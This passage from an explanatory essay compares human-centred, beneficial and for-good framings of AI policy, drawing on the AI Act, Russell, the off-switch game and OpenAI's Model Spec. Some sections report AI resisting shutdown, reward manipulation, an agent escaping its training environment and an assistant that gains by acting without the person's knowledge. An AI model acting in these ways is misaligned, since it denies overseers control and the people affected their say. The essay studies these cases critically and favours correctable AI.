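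The criticism is only half true of the EU guidelines. The expert group wrote about humanity and the common good, and one of its seven requirements concerns society and the environment, including the effects of AI on elections. The criticism fits Article 14 better. The human there is the person operating the system, and the five abilities resemble usability requirements. A rejected job applicant has no role in the oversight. Other provisions of the Act let applicants ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision, and require some organisations, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

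Sigfrids and colleagues also object that policy papers use "human-centric" mainly to mean that AI should respect human rights. They consider rights necessary but insufficient. Suppose a school gives every pupil an AI tutor that protects their data, treats them equally and lets the teacher switch it off. Three years later, the pupils write worse than earlier classes did. Few parents would call the tutor human-centred, even though it would be hard to name a right that the school has violated.

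A defender of the rights approach could answer that rights cover more than this suggests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes economic and social rights as well as civil ones, and Sen's argument that rights cover opportunities would make the pupils' education a matter of rights too. Courts can also enforce rights but not flourishing. People disagree about what flourishing is, and many would rather not have a ministry decide for them. This is a good reason to keep rights as the legal minimum, but it does not justify a government considering only rights when it decides which tutors to buy.

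The last complaint is that nobody has defined the phrase. Sigfrids and colleagues argue that without a definition, officials cannot put it into practice, and organisations can point to their guidelines while carrying on as before. In DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch agree that no settled definition exists and try to supply one, drawing on work that the EU's foreign policy service paid for. They connect the approach with the seven requirements in ethics and identify it with the AI Act in law. But the purpose of the AI Act is to promote human-centric AI, so the legal part of their definition is circular.

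Aguerre and Hasselbalch are more informative about where the approach should lead. They would put human welfare and flourishing ahead of an AI system's economic success, which at least ranks two values. Their position is also stronger than that of the official texts, since the OECD wants its human-centric approach to preserve "economic incentives to innovate" and the Commission expected the economic benefits of ethics to cover its costs.

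The missing definition does less harm in a law than in a strategy. Legislators often state a purpose in broad terms and then define the duties precisely, as they did with Article 14. The complaint is justified for a national strategy that promises human-centric AI, because such a strategy usually comes with no such duties.

Sigfrids and colleagues propose that governments assess AI from three perspectives. For the fall detector, a user-centred check would cover whether the woman can cancel an alarm. A community-centred check would include her daughter, the care workers and the neighbours. A society-centred check would cover what happens to home visits across the town and who decides how to spend the savings. The proposal depends on people taking part in such decisions, which requires trust and openness about how the systems work. These checks would have found the problem that the usability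 testers missed, but they would not remove the conflict if the woman likes her detector and the care workers want their visits back.

### Which humans are at the centre

Other critics focus more on the word "human" than on policy. Some draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man", as both the student and the object of science, is a recent invention that may one day disappear.

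These critics suspect that AI has always been human-centred, because people build it for human purposes and nobody describes their own work as machine-centred. Shneiderman called for a "second Copernican revolution" to put humans at the centre of AI, although Copernicus moved us away from the centre. But the contrast between human-centred and machine-centred AI does not require anyone to love machines more than people. The engineers whom Cooley criticised were human and worked for human employers, but they still did not design the lathe around the turner.

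A more serious worry is that calling some values more human than others requires an idea of what a human being really is. People have used such ideas to treat others as less than human, in slavery and in genocide. Augmentation could renew the problem if those who refuse to work with AI come to look deficient. The phrase "human values" is not tied to a legal standard, but the policy texts partly answer the worry by tying the word "human" to human rights law, which protects people because they were born, regardless of what they can do.

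The same critics find it contradictory that the usual remedy for bias is more human involvement, since AI systems discriminate because of human data, design choices and interpretation. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because an editor can catch a writer's mistakes, although both are human, if the editor does not share the writer's blind spots. So the benefit of human oversight under Article 14 depends on who does it, and also on whether they have time to examine a decision before approving it.

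*Making sense of the 'Human' in human‑centered AI* (2025) studies the best-known writing in the field and identifies five features in how it treats the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, the human in these texts is the same everywhere, stands alone, uses tools to reach goals, consists mainly of a mind and ranks above the rest of nature. The paper favours the view of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt that human life is essentially political, and that people become who they are by speaking and acting among others who differ from them.

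On Arendt's view, a woman who adjusts the settings of her fall detector exercises only a minor kind of agency. She would exercise a more important kind at a public meeting about the cuts to home visits, where she might also change her mind. The southern African idea of Ubuntu, often summed up as "a person is a person through other people", leads to a similar criticism of individualism.

Policy texts are less open to this objection than design research, since both the OECD and the EU expert group include democracy among the values that AI should respect. But they mostly treat democracy as something AI should not damage, rather than as a way for people to make decisions about AI. The European Commission suggested that companies could set up ways for citizens to take part in development, and called it "advisable to consult stakeholders". Neither is required, and a company can consult people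 and then do what it had already planned.

Feminist critics add that the supposedly neutral human has often been a man. The French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man and of the citizen in 1789 without giving women the vote, and Olympe de Gouges answered two years later with a declaration of the rights of woman. In AI, the equivalent is a system that works worse for women because the people it was tested on were mostly men. The EU guidelines and the OECD principles both call for fairness and non-discrimination, which covers this case. That requirement is less suited to the case of women who look after relatives without pay, and for whom a fall detector may mean extra work at night. The detector would place the same burden on a man in that position, but women are more often in it.

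*A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024) keeps the phrase but tries to repair it. Drawing on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, it argues for a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability and the capacity for something new. It connects this view with epistemic injustice, the wrong of not taking someone seriously as a source of knowledge. For example, a care service might believe a fall detector's log over an old woman who insists she never fell. Oversight by a trained operator might not help her, because the operator may trust the log too.

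None of these objections is a reason for AI policy to stop putting people first. Most of them show that talking about "the human" obscures differences between people, and a policymaker can respond by naming the people concerned. For example, "this system must leave nurses free to overrule it" is clearer and easier to check than "this system is human-centred".

### Animals, the environment and AI models

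Specifying which people an AI system should serve does not help animals. Suppose a farmer installs cameras and AI in a poultry shed to keep more hens in the same space. The farmer can overrule the system at any time, shoppers get cheaper eggs, and the software violates nobody's human rights. By most definitions of human-centred AI, this system is a success, even though it leaves the hens worse off.

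The policy texts cover more than people. The European Commission wanted developers to take account of AI's impact on "the environment and other sentient beings". The OECD aims at good outcomes for "people and the planet", and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024. Sustainability is one of Japan's three values, and Article 1 of the AI Act mentions environmental protection. But much of this concerns the environment as something people need. The Commission's ideal, for example, is that all humans, including future generations, should benefit from biodiversity. Animals such as hens are covered only by the phrase "other sentient beings", in a non-binding guideline.

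Defenders can reply that centring humans does not mean that only humans count. A patient-centred hospital puts patients' needs before administrative convenience, but nobody takes the name to mean that it may mistreat its nurses. Similarly, "human-centred" can mean that people should control AI and answer for what it does, including what it does to animals. The reply works as an account of what the phrase means, but the phrase is a weaker guide to action, because a farm inspector relying on it alone has no reason to object to the shed. Protection for the hens has to come from animal welfare law or from a principle that mentions them.

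In 2026 the debate about whose interests count, besides those of humans, extended to AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October that from 12 November it would forbid users to engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) that the ban is for extreme cases and leaves users free to lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is very unsure whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and it does not claim that they can suffer.

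Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, disagrees. He holds that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, so there is nobody to protect. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he also considers such protection "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

Only the first of these arguments depends on whether models can feel anything. If that argument is right, the ban protects nothing, though it may still discourage habits that people would carry over to one another. If it is wrong, a policy that considers only humans would permit cruelty to beings that can suffer. The Commission's 2019 wording would then arguably cover those beings, although it was presumably written with animals in mind. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so both sides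 are acting under uncertainty for now, and a ban on pointless cruelty places little burden on users.

Suleyman's second argument would matter even if models could suffer, because it concerns the danger to people. It is a prediction about training, and researchers could investigate it by comparing models that learn such things with models that do not. It is also more relevant to what companies teach their models than to how users may treat them, since a company could forbid cruelty to a model without telling the model anything about its own importance.

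The ban does not give models a say in what people do with them, and Anthropic can still correct a model or switch it off. Human-centred AI would conflict with a proposal that a model's interests should sometimes outweigh a person's decision to stop it. For high-risk systems, Article 14 gives priority to the person's decision.

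## Beneficial AI: judging AI by its effects on humanity

Beneficial AI is the broadest of the four framings because it judges AI by its effects on everyone. AI researchers popularised the phrase from 2015 onwards. Many of them were thinking of highly capable machines, including some that people might be unable to switch off.

### The open letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The institute works to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. An open letter followed on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies such risks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports that four days later Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced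 a $10 million gift for research.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) made a modest request for more research, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 11,000 people have signed it, including Yann LeCun, who has since dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to do so unless people stop building it.

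Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave examples of the research in an agenda with the same title. They observed that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and they wanted the field to aim at the greatest benefit to society. By "robust" they meant that the benefits are guaranteed. They began with near-term matters such as wages, privacy and self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, they wrote, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The people killed by the cars can be identified, but nobody can tell which 20,000 people were saved. Someone who judges only by outcomes would still call the cars a great success.

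Companies adopted similar language when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 "to benefit people and society". The Future of Life Institute's second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, produced 23 principles. The first is that researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) points out that the Asilomar principles, the Partnership and the EU's expert group all used the phrase "empower as many people as possible", but did not always make clear who would gain power or how.

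### Why advanced AI gets so much weight

Judging AI by its outcomes means considering both how bad a result would be and how likely it is, usually by multiplying the two. By this method, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive counts the same as the certain death of 8 million, about as many as die on American roads in 200 years. Counting people not yet born makes the figure far larger. Human-centred design starts from a product and its users, so it gives designers no comparable reason to think about extinction.

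Russell and his co-authors did not claim that such a disaster was likely. They compared research on it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They also warned against confident dismissals. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past records, and no such records exist for human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that he would tell governments there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. He has also put the existential risk at more than 50 percent. These figures are informed guesses, but almost any figure in that range would justify paying for some research.

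It matters more for some later demands. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects human extinction if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people in every important ability. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. A ban could delay cures for diseases, so its supporters need a stronger case than the one for home insurance.

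### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made the fullest case for beneficial AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Researchers usually call a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives. Russell proposed that they should instead aim for beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Civil engineers have no special term for bridges that stay up, and he thinks good work in AI should likewise ordinarily mean building beneficial machines.

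His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems may come to make better decisions than people in most areas.
2. A system with a fixed objective looks for the best way to achieve it, whether or not its designers would approve.
3. Designers cannot write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out.
4. The system has a reason to stop people from changing it or switching it off, because it would then be less likely to achieve the objective.
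5. So the more capable the system is, the more harm the missing part does and the harder it is to put right.
6. Designers should therefore build machines that pursue what people want and remain unsure what that is.

The first premise was speculative in 2015 but is much harder to dismiss now. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) counts the proof among the reasons for the current alarm. Proving theorems is still some way from running a company or an army.

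A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the second and third premises. If its objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will do best by dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, even though its owner wanted a clean floor. This mistake is easy to see and correct, but Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone could find and correct such mistakes in broad goals. Their example was turning a whole body of law into an objective. Legislators rely on judges to apply the law flexibly and to share some background values, which a machine may lack.

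The second premise fits today's language models less well, since developers train them on examples and ratings instead of writing down an objective. But the 2015 agenda already described a related problem. A capable system that learns from rewards may try to manipulate the reward, for example by impressing the people who rate it without doing the job well.

The fourth premise can hold even if a machine does not fear death, because staying on is useful for almost any task. A system that is off cannot fetch the coffee, for example. But the premise assumes that the system can plan around the switch and that nobody has designed out the tendency to stay on. Russell and his co-authors thought that some designs might remove this tendency, and used the term "corrigible" for systems that do not resist correction.

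Even if all of this is right, the sixth step is only one possible response. Designers could also limit a system's goals or keep it in a sealed environment. Bensinger and colleagues would rather nobody built such systems for now.

### The assistance game and the off switch

Russell proposes a design called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and both are scored on how well the person gets what she wants. Only the person knows what that is, and perhaps not perfectly. The machine starts by assigning probabilities to a range of guesses, then revises them as it observes what she does. For example, if the woman with the fall detector keeps undoing the lock on her cooker, the machine should raise its estimate of how much she cares about cooking.

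A machine like this can have a reason to let people switch it off, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an AI assistant that handles the woman's paperwork can accept a place for her in sheltered housing. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the move would suit her, which would be worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that it would make her miserable, which would be worth −20.

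- If the assistant accepts the place without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, nothing changes and the value is 0.
- If it tells her the plan and leaves the switch to her, she allows a good move and stops a bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The assistant does best by deferring to her, although nobody has programmed it to obey, because she has information it lacks and the switch lets her act on that information.

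The result depends on several assumptions. The woman has to know whether the move would suit her and act on what she knows. Asking her must not have a downside, such as losing the flat to someone else. The switch has to work, and the assistant has to describe the flat honestly instead of choosing words to win her consent. Its only goal must be her good, and its doubts must be realistic, because an assistant that is wrongly certain the move is good will expect no benefit from asking.

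People also make mistakes about their own lives. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20, which comes to 6 − 14*e*. The table shows what deferring is worth at some values of *e*, both for this assistant and for one that is 90 percent sure the move would suit her.

| What the assistant does | 60 percent sure | 90 percent sure |
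|---|---|---|
| Accepts the place without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers, and she is never wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Defers, and she is wrong 10 percent of the time | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Defers, and she is wrong 20 percent of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Defers, and she is wrong half the time | −1 | 3.5 |

In the first column, her mistakes make the assistant more cautious, and it should drop the plan if she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. The second column is more worrying because, once she is wrong more than about 18 percent of the time, the assistant does better by accepting the place without her knowledge, even though its only goal is still her good.

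The case for the off switch weakens as machines become more confident in their judgement and people look less reliable by comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that this is realistic, since people who had the final say tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI was stronger. A defender of the switch can reply that the assistant's confidence may be mistaken, and that the same mistake may occur in every home that uses the product. That is a good reason for designers to keep machines uncertain about their own judgement, but it does not strengthen the case for the switch when a machine is in fact right 90 percent of the time and has estimated its accuracy correctly.

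### Beneficial to whom?

The assistant serves only one person. But most AI systems affect many people who want different things, so someone has to decide how to combine their interests. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of aggregation.

Suppose the care service is considering replacing home visits with fall detectors for two clients, Ada and Ben. Ada finds the visits tiresome and is afraid of falling, so the change is worth +30 to her. Ben cannot wash without help and sees nobody else all week, so it is worth −20 to him. The total is +10. A report to the town council might describe this as an average gain of 5 per client, which could suggest a modest improvement for everyone. Another plan might bring Ada and Ben 4 each, for a total of 8. A machine that maximises the total would choose the first plan, even though Ben would lose the help he needs to wash.

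Making the machine less certain about what Ada and Ben want does not solve this. It could have full information about their wishes and still have to choose between them. The off switch does not help much either, because Ben would press it and Ada would not.

Ada could give Ben 25 of her 30 points as compensation, leaving both better off by 5, but only if her gain came in a form she could hand over, and perhaps nobody would ever ask her to. There is also no agreed way to measure Ada's relief and Ben's distress on one scale, and a machine that relied on how strongly people expressed their wishes would favour those who complain the loudest.

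In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the difficulty by imagining a household robot that counts everyone's interests equally, and so leaves its owner without dinner to help people abroad who need it more. Few customers would buy such a robot. One that served only its owner would sell better, but it might cheat other people on the owner's behalf.

Companies can also make the total look better by counting their own profits. London and Heidari cite a review by Jobin and colleagues (2019) in which about half of the frameworks for responsible AI did not mention benefit. Some of those that did counted economic gains to the developers, so an AI product that does not work could qualify as beneficial if it sells.

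### Benefit as what people are able to do

London and Heidari try to define benefit without adding up benefits across people. They use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which concerns what people are actually able to do and be. They start from the formula *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), in which what a person does and is (*b*) depends on her resources (*x*), the society she lives in (*s*), her own characteristics (*c*) and how she uses all these (*f*). A library book, for example, is of no use to someone who cannot see, was never taught to read or lives too far from the library.

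A person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all lives open to her. Her *real* freedom, *Q*\*, is the subset in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten of these capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. London and Heidari then set two conditions that any acceptable use of AI must meet for each person it affects, including people who are not users.

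1. It must not leave *Q*\* empty. The person must still have at least one way of living above all the minimums.
2. For each of the best lives that were open to her, judged by her own considered values, she must still have one at least as good.

If Ben has no other way to keep clean and see people, replacing his visits fails the first condition, and Ada's 30 points make no difference. London and Heidari also avoid adding up the parts of a single life. They score each of a person's goals separately, so a longer life does not automatically make up for losing friends.

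A system that meets the conditions is permissible but not necessarily beneficial. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds an option. For example, a smart speaker lets people play music without reaching for a phone, which makes no important difference to most of them. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities or helps with the plans that make up a good life for her. They give the example of an older person who loves cooking but has begun to forget what is in the cupboard. An AI system could plan the meals, keep track of the shopping and guide her through the recipe. This is much better than locking the cooker, but she would come to depend on the system, which London and Heidari acknowledge makes its failures more serious.

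The account handles Ben's case well but some ordinary conflicts less well. Suppose two people apply for the one job they have always wanted, and honest software ranks one above the other. The loser's life is now worse by her own values, so the second condition, taken literally, forbids the ranking. The first condition can also conflict with itself. Suppose Ada would lie on her kitchen floor for hours without a detector, and the service cannot afford both a detector for her and visits for Ben. One of them will then fall below the minimum whatever the service does. Someone has to make a trade-off, and the conditions do not specify how.

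Much also depends on where the minimums are set and who counts as affected. London and Heidari leave largely open who counts, although they would give priority to people society has neglected. Their account is still better than a bare total, because a town council using it would at least have to find out what happens to Ben.

### Present harms and humanity's future

Another objection to beneficial AI is that talk about humanity's future draws attention away from people, like Ben, whom AI is harming now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks. They wanted attention for harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration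 of power in a few companies.

They object partly because, once extinction is on the list of problems, its size can outweigh everything else, however uncertain its probability. A wrongly rejected welfare claim will always seem minor next to 8 billion deaths, and a government that ranked problems this way might never address it.

The 2015 agenda is a partial answer, since it covers jobs, privacy and autonomous weapons before superintelligence. It also raises the concern that losses from automation might fall unequally "along lines of race, class, and gender". The two kinds of harm can also have the same cause. For example, software that rejects valid benefit claims because its designers rewarded it for saving money has the same fault as the vacuum cleaner.

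Hoes and Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's existence made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. They remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the claim that the public can only worry about one thing. It is weaker evidence about parliamentary time or research budgets, which are limited, so a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may well neglect benefit claims.

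The line between present and future risks has also become less clear. In 2015 a machine escaping its container was an example for a research agenda. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Critics can no longer call this kind of risk hypothetical, though they can still doubt that it leads to extinction.

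### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, whose stated mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, used the framing again in October 2026 in the title of an announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained the revision by saying that models now take actions with larger consequences, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover.

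Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values in OpenAI's new Model Spec. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care for the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

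The Spec addresses the difficulty in the off-switch example. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Models must also support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down.

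Under this rule, the assistant that is 90 percent sure has to ask the woman about the sheltered housing, even if she is wrong so often that asking lowers the expected value from 7 to 6.8. OpenAI has made deference a duty instead of leaving it to the model's calculations. Relatedly, the AI commentator Mowshowitz describes the five values as rules of action. A document that promises beneficial AI therefore mostly regulates what models may do and does not specify how good the results must be.

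London and Heidari would allow a little more interference. They describe two friends talking on a subway platform. One, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto the wrong train, and the other pulls him off. They think this is justified if the second friend knows what the first would choose, the first is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and the pull does no harm out of proportion to the mistake. They say such cases are rare. An AI system that talks to millions of people would have many opportunities to misjudge them, so OpenAI's stricter wording seems sensible for now.

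The Spec is less clear on who benefits. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. The model is meant to be faithful mainly to these three. If the care service uses a model to plan its cuts, the service is the user, and Ben has to rely on the values of care and minimising harm. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model how to handle a hard case such as this. He also regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling models to love humanity, along with guidance it described as a matter of style.

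### Is human control a means or a value?

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They want all leading AI companies to make the same commitment.

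They proposed that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Constantin points out that the two did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

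Human control could matter in this proposal for two reasons. It could be a means to good outcomes, as in the off-switch example, where the switch is valuable only because it prevents bad moves and would be useless if the assistant could never be wrong about the woman. Or control could be valuable in itself, so that people would lose something by handing over their future even to a machine that ran it well.

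Some of OpenAI's statements support the first reading. The limits can loosen as confidence in safety measures grows, which makes sense if their purpose is to prevent harm. Even if the limits are only a means to that end, they can matter a great deal when the harm is permanent, and nobody can take control back from a superintelligence that turns out to have the wrong goals.

Other statements fit the second reading better. Altman and Brockman wrote that even "perfectly aligned AI", meaning AI with exactly the right aims, might be beyond our control if it were far beyond our understanding (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). If control were only a means, it is hard to see why losing it to a perfectly aligned machine would be a problem. They might answer that control would still be needed as a safeguard, because nobody could verify that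 the machine's aims were perfect. But Altman had also said earlier in November that people should not be reduced to tasks that AI systems consider worthy of reward (webindia123, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2026). This is an objection to a way of life, and it would apply even if everyone were healthy and safe.

The word "never" also suggests a separate value. OpenAI credits AI with helping to find treatments for diseases, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. Someone who cared only about outcomes would have to weigh the people those treatments would save against the danger of losing control, and would build the superintelligence once the danger was small enough. Altman and Brockman's commitment, read literally, rules out that comparison.

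The capability account offers a middle position between the two readings. Nussbaum's list includes control over one's environment, so control is part of benefit, and a future in which people had no such control would not count as beneficial, however long they lived. This answer is attractive, and it agrees with Sen's view that neither well-being nor agency can be reduced to the other. But it creates a problem for anyone who wants "beneficial" to name a single quantity that a machine can maximise, because the machine would again have at least two things to weigh.

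Suppose safety research succeeded and a company could prove that its superintelligence would always act in people's interests. A regulator should then lift the limits on the system if human control is only a means. But if control is also valuable in itself, people would still have a reason to keep some decisions, including ones the machine would make better.

They would also have to decide which people. If one company kept perfect control of a superintelligence and used it to rule over everyone else, humans would still be in control of the future. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that a small number of companies or countries should not hold the power of advanced AI, and OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that neither the benefits of AI nor control over it should be concentrated in a few hands. But the two principles of November concern the gap between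 AI and people, and neither limits the gap between the people who control AI and everyone else.

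## AI for good: choosing social problems for AI to solve

Supporters of AI for good start with social problems that people already want to solve and ask where AI could help. This makes it the easiest of the four framings to illustrate, because almost everyone supports goals such as finding cancers earlier. It is harder to say what qualifies a project as AI for good, or how much good the projects have done.

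### From data science to a UN summit

The phrase "AI for good" grew out of "data science for social good". KDD, a leading conference on data mining, made that its theme in 2014 and defined it as "applying data science to improve civic and social outcomes". The universities of Chicago and Washington ran programmes under the same name, while Harvard and the University of Southern California (USC) used "AI for social good". Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, found that Google, Facebook, IBM and Intel had web pages on "AI for social good" and Microsoft had one on "AI for good". The governments of India, China and the United States had similar initiatives.

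Some early definitions focused on problems that the market neglects. In *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet quote one from a 2017 workshop of the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body. It describes research that improves many people's lives even though it "may not have direct economic impact or return". By this definition, better fraud detection for a credit card company would not count, because the company already has good reason to pay for it.

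Also in 2017, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The summit came out of a collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects, and became annual. The ITU convenes it with the Swiss government, and sponsors have included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Alibaba and Huawei.

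Companies also contribute staff. Google and Microsoft have lent data scientists to other organisations or given them time for social projects, according to *AI for social good*, a report by Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues (2024) for the consultancy McKinsey.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition counts a project as AI for good if it deals with a worthy subject, such as health, hunger or climate change. This definition is easy to apply, but it ignores everything about the project except its subject. IBM's software for cancer doctors was about health, yet it suggested wrong treatments. IBM had trained it on invented patient records and American medical protocols, and doctors lost trust in it.

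People can also agree that a domain is good and still disagree about a project in it. In 2019 the UN's World Food Programme, which exists to feed people, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company that also builds crime prediction systems. Groups concerned with the responsible use of data protested against the partnership, even though its domain was obviously good.

A second definition uses the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Governments have agreed on the goals and their 169 targets, so a project that serves one can claim public backing. Bankhwal and colleagues sorted about 600 possible uses of AI by goal. But the goals are so broad that they exclude little. For parts of their analysis, they left out three goals, including the one on decent work and economic growth, because most projects would fit them. McKinsey's *AI for social good* (2024), a shorter web version of the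 report, adds that more than half the private money for clean energy and climate action went to self-driving vehicles. Under this definition, a car company can therefore qualify as AI for good if it expects its cars to use less fuel.

*How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), by philosophers and computer scientists at Oxford, proposes judging projects by how people design and run them. It defines AI for social good as designing, developing and using AI in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems that harm human life or the natural world, bring about developments that are socially preferable or environmentally sustainable, or both. The definition itself is based on results and does not specify who decides what is "socially preferable". The conditions on design come from seven factors that Floridi and colleagues consider essential.

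In the fall detector example from the earlier sections, a care service could hide the cameras in the woman's flat. The project would still belong to the domain of health and serve the health goal. Only the definition by design would count against it, because nobody asked for her consent.

### The seven factors

Floridi and colleagues searched five databases for projects described as serving social good, examined 27 of them, both successes and failures, and used them to identify the factors below.

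1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment. Designers state requirements such as safety so that a test could show them to be unmet, and they test in small, protected settings before larger ones. The designers of software for planning patrols against poachers had assumed flat ground, and found their mistake in the field.
2. Safeguards against manipulation. If a school judges teachers by how many of their pupils a model rates as at risk, and the model relies on maths grades, a teacher can inflate the grades.
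3. Interventions that suit the people who receive them. Software that reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine lets them decline, then asks again later.
4. Explanations that suit the people who receive them, and a purpose they can find out.
5. Privacy and consent. To check whether hospital staff cleaned their hands, one team used depth images, which do not identify people, instead of ordinary video. Their system still beat existing methods.
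6. Situational fairness. Designers remove data that has no bearing on the outcome and could bring in bias, unless keeping it serves a purpose such as safety or inclusion.
7. "Human-friendly semanticisation", which means leaving people free to decide what things mean to them. A family might let software sort photographs of a dead grandmother by date, but should choose for itself which ones to remember her by.

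The factors can conflict. Hiding how a model works makes the model harder to manipulate but also harder to explain. The fourth factor conflicts with itself in one of the main examples, software that chose which homeless young people should learn about HIV prevention and pass the information on to their friends. Shelter staff expected the software to pick the young people with the most friends, but a group of less connected ones was often the better choice. The researchers considered leaving out the calculations and justifying the choices in terms familiar to the staff. This may well win the staff's trust, but it is not very transparent because it omits the real reason for the choices.

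Floridi and colleagues say that a designer should consider each of the seven factors and leave one out only for a clear and morally defensible reason. Even a project that respects all seven may fail to do any good, and they accept that AI is often not the best way to deal with a social problem. They also think it is too crude to divide projects into those that are "for social good" and those that are not. This is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't give a charity or a ministry a way to tell which projects count as AI for social good.

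### Counting the goals that AI could help or hinder

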